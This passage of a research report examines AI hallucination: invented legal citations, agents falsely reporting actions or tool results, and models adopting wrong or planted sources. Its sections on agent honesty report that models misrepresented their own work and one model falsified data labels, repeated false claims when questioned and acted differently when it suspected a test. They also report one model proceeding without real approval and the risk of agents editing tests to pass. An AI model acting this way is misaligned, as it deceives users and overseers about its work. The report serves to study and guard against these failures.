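| The case exists but the quotation doesn't | 20% | Search the judgment for the wording |
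| The case exists but the description is wrong | 26% | Read the judgment |

So a lookup would miss nearly half of these errors. HalluHard likewise found real papers cited for claims they didn't support. A lawyer before the European Court of Human Rights made all three kinds of error. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that her AI-drafted submissions cited invented cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court barred her from representing clients there for two years.

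Charlotin also records arguments based on judgments that a higher court has since overturned, according to Pfefferkorn, who writes about AI at Stanford University. The cited case exists, and the lawyer may have described it accurately. Reading the case more carefully won't reveal the problem, because it was overturned in a later judgment.

### What courts require

US courts already expect lawyers to read the cases they cite. The judge in *Flycatcher* relied on an earlier appeals court decision to that effect, and held that the lawyer would have broken the rules simply by submitting cases without reading them. She did not object to using AI for research and writing.

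Some courts have added explicit rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Other courts rely on existing duties. Vaquill notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered and rejected a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned.

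The duty applies whatever tool the lawyer uses. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI product sold to law firms, and the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal companies. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for retrieval-based legal research tools.

Courts have also ruled on how to correct an error. The Ninth Circuit tells lawyers who discover one to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose where it came from. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the invented cases from their filing but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The judge in Oregon held that this did not correct the error and called it a coverup.

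The same rule would improve automatic repairs. If a verifier finds that a cited source doesn't exist, deleting the citation makes the sentence look cleaner but leaves the claim without support. The software should find a real source that supports the claim or remove the claim too.

### How reliably people catch errors

Human review is the usual last safeguard, but the evidence from court cases doesn't show how reliable it is. Charlotin's database contains cases in which somebody eventually noticed the problem. It omits both errors that every reader missed and drafts that a clerk corrected before filing.

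Review can fail when a draft is revised after it is checked and the new version is not checked again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the original judgments or misrepresented them. Some may have been in the first draft, and others may have been new.

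Judges' offices make similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, misidentified the parties, and included invented passages of legislation and statements by people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court issued the draft by mistake. The Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

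Charlotin also lists a Georgia case, *Payne v. State*, and names both a prosecutor and a judge as the parties using AI. The state's supreme court cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back.

In several of these cases, nobody responsible for the document compared it with the sources before it went out. The people who labelled claims for HalluHard did open the sources, and they mostly agreed with each other, but each claim took them about five minutes. At that pace, checking the 60 cases in the *Flycatcher* brief would have taken five hours.

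A verifier can reduce this work by sending people only the claims it blocks. With ProvenanceGuard, people would still have to check 205 claims from 40 answers, which would take about 17 hours at the same pace, and a third of those claims would turn out to be fine. Checking a patient's record may be quicker than checking a research paper. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start approving claims without looking, so the software should show each claim next to the passage it failed to match.

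An organisation can estimate how much its reviewers miss. One way is to plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers find, provided that somebody removes the rest before the drafts go out. Another is to have two people check the same answers separately:

estimated errors = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. The formula assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both skip the same long judgments, or both trust any citation that looks correct, the true total will be higher.

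## Invented actions and tool results in multi-step work

Checking an answer against the shop's policy pages can show whether the refund period is right, but not whether the agent paid the refund. Suppose a customer returns a £60 coat in time. The shop's agent has to find her order, check that the warehouse has the coat, pay the refund and email a confirmation. It then writes, "I've refunded £60 to your card and emailed you a confirmation." The evidence of whether it did so is in the trace and in the records of the payment and email systems.

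An agent doing a job like this can make new kinds of error. It may claim to have sent an email when it didn't or, in programming work, to have run a test or opened a file when it didn't. It may invent a tool's output, for example saying that the warehouse has the coat when the warehouse's system didn't respond. It may call the right tool with a wrong argument, such as another customer's order number. If it picks the wrong order at the start, it can do every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person.

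Agents can make up the arguments they pass to tools. In the AI Village, where agents work on open-ended goals such as reducing global poverty, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists within two weeks. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

### Five kinds of agent hallucination

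In their survey, Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the working cycle, described at the start, in which they occur, and list eighteen causes. The table gives one cause and a likely repair for each type.

| Type | What it covers | One cause | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the goal, dividing it up badly or planning badly | A vague request | Ask the user |
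| Execution | Claiming a step that never happened, choosing a wrong tool or inventing arguments | Inaccurate tool documentation | Correct the documentation |
| Perception | Observations that don't match the surroundings | A distorted camera lens | Repair the camera |
| Memorization | Relying on outdated, invented or mixed-up memories | A summary that left out a detail | Save the original text |
| Communication | Inaccurate or misleading messages between agents | Ambiguous free text | Use a fixed message format |

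The stages show an engineer where to start looking in the trace, and the execution type describes the false refund report well. But the stage doesn't determine the repair. An agent that accurately describes a distorted image is being faithful to a bad source, and training it to be honest won't fix the distortion. Inaccurate tool documentation is also a bad source. Neither case fits well with the survey's view that agent hallucinations mostly arise inside the agent's own processes.

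The survey's definition causes the problem because it covers all "fictitious or erroneous operations". If a customer with two orders writes "refund my order" and the agent refunds the newer one, then reports exactly what it did, it has planned badly but made nothing up. The agent should have asked the customer which order to refund. A verifier that compares the report with the log would not detect this error, because the two match.

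Calculation errors are harder to classify. An agent that adds £60 and £25 and reports £75 has stated a total its figures don't support, so even the narrow definition arguably covers the error. But "wrong sum" would be a more useful label for an engineer than "hallucination", because it points to the fix, which is to let a program do the addition.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a long job ends in a wrong answer, somebody has to find out where it went wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can do this. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who defined hallucination by its reference world.)

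The benchmark's traces come from seven agent frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to tools and manage its steps. The tasks came from public test sets on general knowledge, science, mathematics, office-style assistance and tool use. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The final collection has 693 traces, averaging 7.6 steps. The benchmark counts the 443 traces with wrong answers as hallucinated, and the other 250 have right answers.

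For each wrong answer, the benchmark defines the responsible step as

the smallest t for which y(t) = the correct answer

Here y(t) is the answer the agent reaches if someone corrects step t and the agent redoes every later step. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order at step 1, reads a price of £45 at step 2 and refunds £45 at step 4. Correcting either the order at step 1 or the amount at step 4 would fix the result, so step 1 is the responsible step because it comes earlier.

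The rule works well for a single chain of errors. If the agent makes two unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong price and a wrong delivery charge, correcting only one may leave the total wrong, in which case no step qualifies. The rule also depends only on the final answer. An agent that answers correctly but falsely claims to have double-checked is classed as not hallucinating, so AgentHallu can't measure how often agents misreport their own work.

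Ten annotators with graduate-level training in AI labelled the traces, using worked solutions and suggested labels from language models. They followed each error back to the step that introduced it. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time, so even people who had the correct answer found this difficult.

The table shows how often five commercial models picked the right step when they read a whole trace at once.

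| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9% | 28.1% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 30.5% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
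| Random choice | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The five models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors, which include missing calls, unnecessary calls and wrong arguments. The two OpenAI models did worse than random choice. (The paper's introduction gives 11.6% as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but the results table shows it is the average.) Annotators agreed more often on tool-use tasks than on any others, so these errors weren't unusually ambiguous. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track how each call changes the state of the system. Eight open models averaged 10.9% over all errors, barely better than chance.

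Judging whether a trace contained any hallucination was also hard. GPT-5 did best, with 70.6% of its verdicts correct, but labeling every trace as hallucinated would have been correct 63.9% of the time.

Reading the trace one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the responsible step to 42.7%, but required more than three times as much input text. GPT-5's accuracy fell with trace length, from 40.3% on traces of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

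All these scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary work, because the researchers removed easy traces. They had four models judge every trace and dropped those on which all four agreed. Suppose all four judges find the right step in 500 of 1,000 failed traces, and one judge then finds it in 40% of the rest. Its benchmark score is 40%, although it got 70% of the original traces right. The filter also drops traces on which all four judges made the same mistake, which raises the scores, but these are probably rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the judges, so the filter removed some of their successes.

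The "human interaction" column contains 73 traces in which the user supplied false information and the agent relied on it. This report defines that as a failure of the source. If a customer gives the wrong purchase date and the agent calculates her deadline correctly from it, the agent needs a way to check the date against the order. Such cases belong in a test of finding the faulty step, but counting all 443 would overstate how often the agents made something up.

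### Fifty steps at 99%

Long jobs leave more room for something to go wrong. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

To get through 95% of such jobs without an error, the agent would need about 99.9% reliability at each step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but often neither is true. If 1% of jobs start with a misreading that ruins all 50 steps and the other 99% go perfectly, each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, but 99% of the jobs succeed instead of 61%. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, since one misreading tends to cause several errors.

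Agents can also recover from errors. For example, if the order system reports that an order doesn't exist, the agent can look again. If the agent or its software catches and repairs four out of five errors, the reliability of each step rises to 99.8%, and about 90% of 50-step jobs succeed. On the other hand, the 61% estimate may be too optimistic if later steps are harder, for instance because the agent is working from summaries that have lost details.

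If 99% is the reliability of a step when everything before it went right, 61% of jobs finish without an error, regardless of how an early error affects later steps. That effect does change the damage in the other 39% of jobs. For example, a wrong order number at step 2 can lead to 48 steps of careful work on the wrong order.

### Controls from the tool call to the final report

The shop can put a control at each point where an invented detail might enter the job, starting with the tool call.

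With **typed tool calls**, the software defines in advance which fields a call must contain and which values it accepts. If a refund call needs an order number and an amount, for example, the software would reject one with no amount. It would also reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent with an incomplete plan may make up a missing argument, so fields should also accept "unknown", and the software should then ask the customer for the missing value.

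A type check can't catch an invented value that has the right format. The AI Village's made-up email addresses, for example, could easily have passed one. A safer email tool would accept only a customer number and look up the address in the shop's records. Similarly, a refund tool can reject any amount above the price of the order.

Software can copy results from the tool log so that the agent doesn't write them itself. For example, when the agent reports a refund, it writes a placeholder such as REFUND_AMOUNT, and the software fills in £60 from the payment tool's output. If no refund went through, the software has no value to fill in and doesn't send the sentence. Only the tools should be able to write tool outputs into the log, because otherwise a later step may treat the agent's invention as a real result. A tool that is down should return an explicit error, because the agent may well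 read an empty list as "no orders found".

A logged call doesn't guarantee that anything changed, so the software should check the final state. Lin and colleagues give the example of a command to turn off the lights that fails 10% of the time because of network delays or system errors. After a refund, the software should confirm that the payment system shows exactly one £60 refund for that order. This also catches duplicate refunds by an agent that tried again after a slow response. For code, a separate program can run its own copy of the tests, so that the agent can't pass by editing them.

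These checks establish only what happened, so they will also confirm a refund that the agent paid because of an outdated page.

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until the software or a person has checked the work so far. Suppose the agent has a 0.61 chance of completing a 50-step job without an error, and that a check catches every error and the agent can start again. With a single check at the end, it needs 50/0.61, or about 83, steps on average to finish. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the faulty block, and the average falls to about 55. Payments and emails are hard to undo, so a check should come before them.

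Developers can also instruct a model to ask for approval at such points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's tests and risks, compares results without and with such a policy in simulated workplaces:

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
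| Data disclosure | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| All outcomes | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |

The tasks deliberately included many traps, such as ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so rates on ordinary tasks should be lower. The policy greatly helped the older model but made little difference to the newer one, which already caused few such outcomes.

An instruction still leaves the model to decide when it needs approval and whether approval has been given. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the same document, tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including some that it had recognised as automated. A refund tool that requires a code from a member of staff before it pays would take both decisions away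 from the model. The person approving should see the actual order number and amount from the call, since the agent's description of the call may also be wrong.

**A final report tied to the trace.** Before the customer gets the message, the software splits it into claimed actions and looks for each one in the log:

| Claim | What the log contains | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded £60" | A £60 refund, confirmed by the payment system | Passes it |
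| "I've emailed you a confirmation" | No email call | Removes it, or sends the email |
| "The warehouse has your coat" | A call that returned an error | Blocks it |

The software has to check reported results against the log, as well as reported actions. The log of a failed test run shows that the tests ran, but it doesn't support a claim that they passed. This matching can also produce false alarms, as Maxwell's tool for checking reported actions did. Fixed wording for common actions would make the matching easier.

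Some claims have no log entry to compare them with. If an agent claims to have read a contract carefully, the log can show that it opened the file and which pages reached the model's input, but not whether it read them carefully.

### How accurately agents describe their own work

Recent evidence comes mostly from companies testing their own models. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit misrepresentations of their work, such as reports of actions they hadn't completed or checks they hadn't made. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task would normally need a search, but the search tool didn't work. Sol's final message omitted the tool failure ten times as often as Astra's did.

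Both tests leave out the standard instructions that OpenAI gives its own products to prevent such deception, so deception should be more common in the tests than in what customers see. The results are good reason to think that Astra reports its work more accurately than Sol, but a shop can't use them to estimate how often to expect a false report.

OpenAI also ran a larger experiment that was closer to ordinary work, using 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new ending. A monitoring model checked the results for misbehaviour and raised a low-severity flag on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Typical low-severity problems were overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but the flags cover eleven categories, so these aren't rates of false reporting. Flags for deception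 and concealed uncertainty both became less common.

Another language model supplied the tool responses in that experiment, which could have affected how the agents behaved. When a judge had to pick the real trace from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would have done so 50% of the time if the simulation were undetectable.

Outside summaries of Anthropic's system cards suggest a similar trend for its models. *Section 4a*, which summarizes the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions and in hallucinated inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same site, explains that hallucinated inputs include tools the model claims to have but doesn't, and content it invents when a file is missing. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, finds that honesty improved again in that later model,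 especially in agent work. A model that improves on its predecessor can still make many errors, so the log check is still necessary.

### Mistakes and lies

An agent that tells a customer it emailed her when it didn't may have lost track of its steps or may be deceiving her. Anthropic researchers treat a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. By that standard, someone checking the log can tell that the report is false but not whether it is a lie.

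The AI Village's invented addresses look more like confusion. One of the models later tried to work out why nobody was answering its emails, which would be odd if it remembered making the addresses up. AI Digest leaves open how many of the false statements in the emails were lies.

Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found stronger evidence of intent. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran 20,000 more trials with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. Random slips at the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The prompt evidently changed the model's behaviour, which simple carelessness would not easily explain. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes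 repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Apollo warns against treating the low rate as reassuring. It had only three days for testing, and in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent, since a model may write there that it plans to hide a failure. But OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. Without those details, a monitor may struggle to tell an honest mistake from a strategic one. The lack of a stated plan to deceive is therefore weaker evidence of honesty in Astra than in Sol.

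Some tests first establish what the model believes in order to isolate lying. MASK, for example, measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports an honesty score of 95.4% on MASK for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get a perfect score on such a test and still invent email addresses if it believed they were real.

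The shop can handle both cases by comparing the message with the log. The distinction matters more to the developer. Anthropic found that the most effective ways to make models more honest were training on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. These methods aim to make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge, so they won't help if the agent misread the payment tool's output and doesn't know it.

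### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried training models to admit misbehaviour. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at the company, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that after its normal output the model produces a second one, called a confession, which training rewards only for honesty. A model that misbehaved in the task keeps any reward the misbehaviour earned and gets a further reward for admitting it.

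It is important that the agent keeps its original reward when it confesses. Suppose the agent has falsely claimed to have sent the email, and that a convincing report earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another. The agent gets 2 points if it confesses and 1 if it denies the lie. If it lost the first point by confessing, it would get 1 point either way and have no reason to confess.

Training still rewards the false claim, so the confession reward alone doesn't teach the model to stop making such claims. The customer is better off only if the shop's software checks the confession before sending the message. Barak and his colleagues argue that a reward for honesty alone is harder to exploit than an ordinary task reward, but they only hypothesize that models will become maximally honest in their confessions.

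A confession adds little in the case of the missing email, because the log already shows that the agent never sent it. Confessions could be more useful for faults that the log doesn't record, such as presenting a guess as a finding. But the model can confess only what it recognises as a fault. If it copied "30 days" from a page it didn't know was outdated, it would honestly report that it had followed the shop's policy.

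## Wrong, outdated and planted sources

If a shop's document store contains an outdated refund page that says "30 days", the agent will keep telling customers "30 days" until somebody finds the page and replaces it. Training the agent to abstain, checking every draft and matching every report against the logs won't correct the answer.

### Looking after the sources

Source governance comes down to a few routine jobs, each of which prevents a different failure.

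| Job | What the shop does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Someone approves each page before the agent can search it | The agent answers from a draft or a stranger's forum post |
| Rank | The official policy comes above blog posts and old emails | A popular page beats the right one |
| Date | Each page carries the date when someone last confirmed it | An old page looks as good as a new one |
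| Restrict | The agent sees only pages meant for this customer and purpose | It quotes staff-only terms or another country's rules |
| Refresh | The page's owner rechecks it on a schedule | A page that was right at launch goes out of date |
| Retire | The old version leaves the store when the new one enters | A search returns both 14 and 30 days |
| Log | The software records which version of which page each answer used | Nobody can find the customers who got the wrong answer |

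*Control 2.16*, from a published set of controls for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, covers most of these jobs. Its requirements get stricter as an agent's audience widens. People who build an agent for themselves manage their own sources and review them once a year. An agent shared by a team may use only approved sources, with a named owner and a review every quarter. Enterprise agents, which include customer-facing ones, also need a formal approval process, version records, a log of citations and alerts about ageing pages. The recommended age limit is 90 days, or 30 for regulatory content.

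According to the same document, Microsoft's software has built-in version history and access permissions, but a firm has to set up the approval process itself and build its own checks for tampering and citation accuracy. A firm could therefore complete the built-in part of the control and still have an agent that cites approved pages for things they don't contain.

Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*. The software should update the store whenever a source document changes, record when it added each document, and flag old content before the agent uses it. For prices and stock levels, the agent should query the live system, because even a recent copy may be wrong.

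The shop needs to know both when the software loaded a page and when someone last checked it. If it has only the loading date and reloads all its pages this morning, the outdated refund page will look new. AWS also lets an agent answer from the model's own knowledge when retrieval fails, as long as it tells the user. That is reasonable for a question about how to wash wool, but a question about the shop's refund period should go to staff.

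Ranking sources is hard because software can't measure truth directly. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists substitutes, such as how often others cite a source and which institution backs it. Popularity is a poor substitute. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for cancer information, notes that search engines in Japan order results by how often people visit them, not by accuracy.

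RAND also recommends hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. If a page's hash still matches the one recorded at approval, nobody has edited the page since, though it may already have been wrong then.

### The argument that hallucination is a data problem

Some people go further and argue that poor sources cause most of what users call hallucination. Companies that sell data-governance products often make this argument. Winks (2026) makes it for Atlan in *LLM Knowledge Base Data Quality*. Atlan sells a data catalogue, a tool that records what data a company has and who is responsible for it.

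Engineers spend months adjusting how software splits and searches documents, but that work doesn't test whether the documents are correct. The usual quality measures check whether an answer matches the retrieved text, so an answer that repeats an error in the text can get a perfect score. Large companies also hold conflicting documents that are each correct in their own department. "Revenue" in a sales report may mean everything customers have ordered, while the finance department counts only what accounting rules allow. An agent that retrieves both may combine them into a figure that is wrong by either definition. Most firms can't retrain the model they rent, but they can correct their own pages, and each correction fixes every later answer that uses the page.

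Winks supports the argument with two main results, both second-hand. In a medical test, a system using the same model and the same search fabricated answers to 52% of questions when it searched unvetted material and to almost none when it searched curated content. In another study, adding descriptive labels to documents raised retrieval precision from 73.3% to 82.5%.

The first result mixes two kinds of failure. Unvetted material can contain a false answer, which the agent repeats, or no answer, in which case the agent makes one up. Curation helps with both, but in the second case the agent could also have declined to answer. It will probably guess again when a customer asks about something the curated pages leave out. The second result has little to do with truth. A language model wrote the labels, and as Winks describes the study, nobody corrected or updated a document. The benefit came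 from better labels, which helped the software find relevant passages.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* also suggests a more modest benefit. It compared GPT-4o alone with GPT-4o drawing on a purpose-built collection of cancer information. The collection improved overall quality, mainly because the answers credited their sources better.

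Clean data isn't enough to prevent hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining on error-free text still produces errors. In the HalluHard tests, models misreported genuine papers, which improving those papers would not have prevented.

A model can give an outdated answer without having read an outdated page. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four models named a former officeholder although they had also learned the current one. Putting a date before the question led the models to give the current name in 61% to 81% of these cases. However, the experiment had already established that the models had learned the current name, and its attempt to detect such cases in advance did little better than chance.

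Bad sources cause some wrong answers, as the data-governance argument holds, but its supporters rarely show how many. The share will vary between companies, depending on the state of each company's pages and the quality of its agent.

A rough formula shows why neither kind of work can replace the other. Let s be the share of questions for which the retrieved page is right, and f the share for which the agent reports its page correctly. If a misreported page never produces a right answer by luck, and the two kinds of fault are independent,

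share of right answers = s × f

If 90% of the pages are right and the agent reports them faithfully 90% of the time, 81% of its answers are right. A perfectly faithful agent would raise that only to 90%, because it would repeat every error in the pages. If only 70% of the pages are right and the agent is faithful 95% of the time, 66.5% of its answers are right. Making the agent perfectly faithful would raise that to 70%, while correcting all the pages would raise it to 95%.

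### When a document contradicts the model

Agents sometimes correct a bad page from memory, although the formula assumes they never do. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often this happens, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then again with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one.

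| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

In the remaining cases, the model followed the better source or gave a third answer. All six models relied much more readily on documents than on their own knowledge. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false documents than a normal collection has, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

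On a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg, which was wrong. It changed its answer to the correct dose, 30 mg, when a document gave that figure, but it also changed its answer to 45 mg, which was also wrong, when a document gave that figure instead. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

That example fits the general pattern, in which models accepted a document's figure less often the further it was from their own answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability that a model gave its own answer, it was also 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

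Wu and colleagues also tried to improve these choices. One method compares the probability the model assigns to its answer with and without the document, adjusts for the fact that documents make models more confident in general, and keeps the answer that scores higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the test from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model followed about two thirds fewer false documents but rejected roughly four times as many true ones. In a collection where nearly every page is right, the method could easily do harm.

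Adding four more documents had a similar effect. The rate at which GPT-4o followed false documents fell from 58% to 38%, while the rate for true ones fell from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus had a smaller drop for false documents, from 29% to 24%, but a larger one for true documents, from 90% to 78%.

### Newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a related test on newer models, with 450 questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. The document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model followed it in three situations. In the second, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

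| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These figures don't show that newer models are more easily misled, even though they look much worse than the ones from *ClashEval*. Without the sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and a model that can't name a film's director has little basis for rejecting the name it is given. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one on 95% of the obscure questions, compared with 71% of the well-known ones.

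The third column shows how much the instructions matter. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed it practically every time. But a shop can't just tell its agent to prefer its own knowledge, because the agent would then ignore the refund page as well. Jeripity Venkata didn't test true documents, so the experiment can't show how many good corrections the models would have refused if told to prefer their own knowledge.

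*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change was the best sign that a model would resist a document about it, better than the fact's popularity. This is a problem because retrieval is most useful for facts that change.

### Planted pages

Someone may publish a false page so that an agent will repeat it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how five recent models handle false documents about health, psychology and economics. The study used only questions that every model could already answer correctly at least 80% of the time, so each document contradicted the models' usual answer.

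In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the document's answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The most common failure was adopting the false claim without comment. When Luo and colleagues gave them writing tasks based on the false documents, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which a person reading the answer is also least likely to catch.

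Higher stakes didn't reliably make the models more careful. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the task when the text was for something like an official leaflet than when it was for personal notes. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim.

In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with downloadable weights mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the explanations they gave the user with their answers. An operator who can see that reasoning could have software search it for such remarks and forward them to whoever maintains the page.

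The experiment shows what happens once a false document has reached the model, but not how often planted pages reach it. Luo and colleagues also gave the models no special instructions, and such instructions might have helped. Still, a shop shouldn't count on its agent to spot a plausible fake. Approving pages before admitting them, keeping a short list of permitted websites and storing a hash for each approved page all work without relying on the model's judgement.

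### Following, flagging or overriding the page

A developer has to decide what an agent should do when its page contradicts what the model learned in training.

An agent that always follows the page is predictable. If it gives a wrong answer, someone can trace the answer to the page and fix the page for everyone. Following the page is the natural choice for matters the shop decides, such as refund periods, because the page is the only good evidence. But the agent also passes on every error and planted claim on the page.

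A model that overrides the page with its own knowledge can protect a customer from an obvious mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose. But its knowledge may be older than the page, and correcting an error without reporting it leaves the error in place for the next reader.

Flagging the conflict keeps both pieces of information, but it takes somebody's time, and Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally flag conflicts with correct documents too. The warning also has to be in the answer itself, because people rarely check the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source.

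The best choice depends on how often the pages are wrong. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 questions, 50 of them from false pages. The model's memory conflicts with 40 of the 50 false pages and 95 of the 950 correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong answers | Questions for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the page | 50 | 0 |
| Override the page when memory disagrees | 105 | 0 |
| Send every disagreement to staff | 10 | 135 |

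Overriding the page more than doubles the errors, even if the model is right about all 40 false pages it disputes, because it also rejects 95 good ones. Overriding would do better than following the page only if most of the disputed pages were false. That may be true of random web pages about well-known facts, but it is unlikely for a shop's own policies. Sending disagreements to staff leaves the fewest errors, though catching 40 of the 50 false pages is optimistic if their errors are plausible. A shop could compromise by following the page for cheap items, holding the answer for expensive ones, and telling the page's owner about every disagreement.

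### Counting bad sourcing and bad facts apart

Few large studies grade an answer's sourcing separately from its accuracy. One that does is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

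The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was at fault in 31%, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%, with some answers having more than one problem. These totals imply that at least 6% of answers had significant faults in both sourcing and accuracy, and that between 11% and 25% had a significant sourcing fault but no significant accuracy fault. A single error rate would not have separated sourcing faults from accuracy faults, or shown that Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

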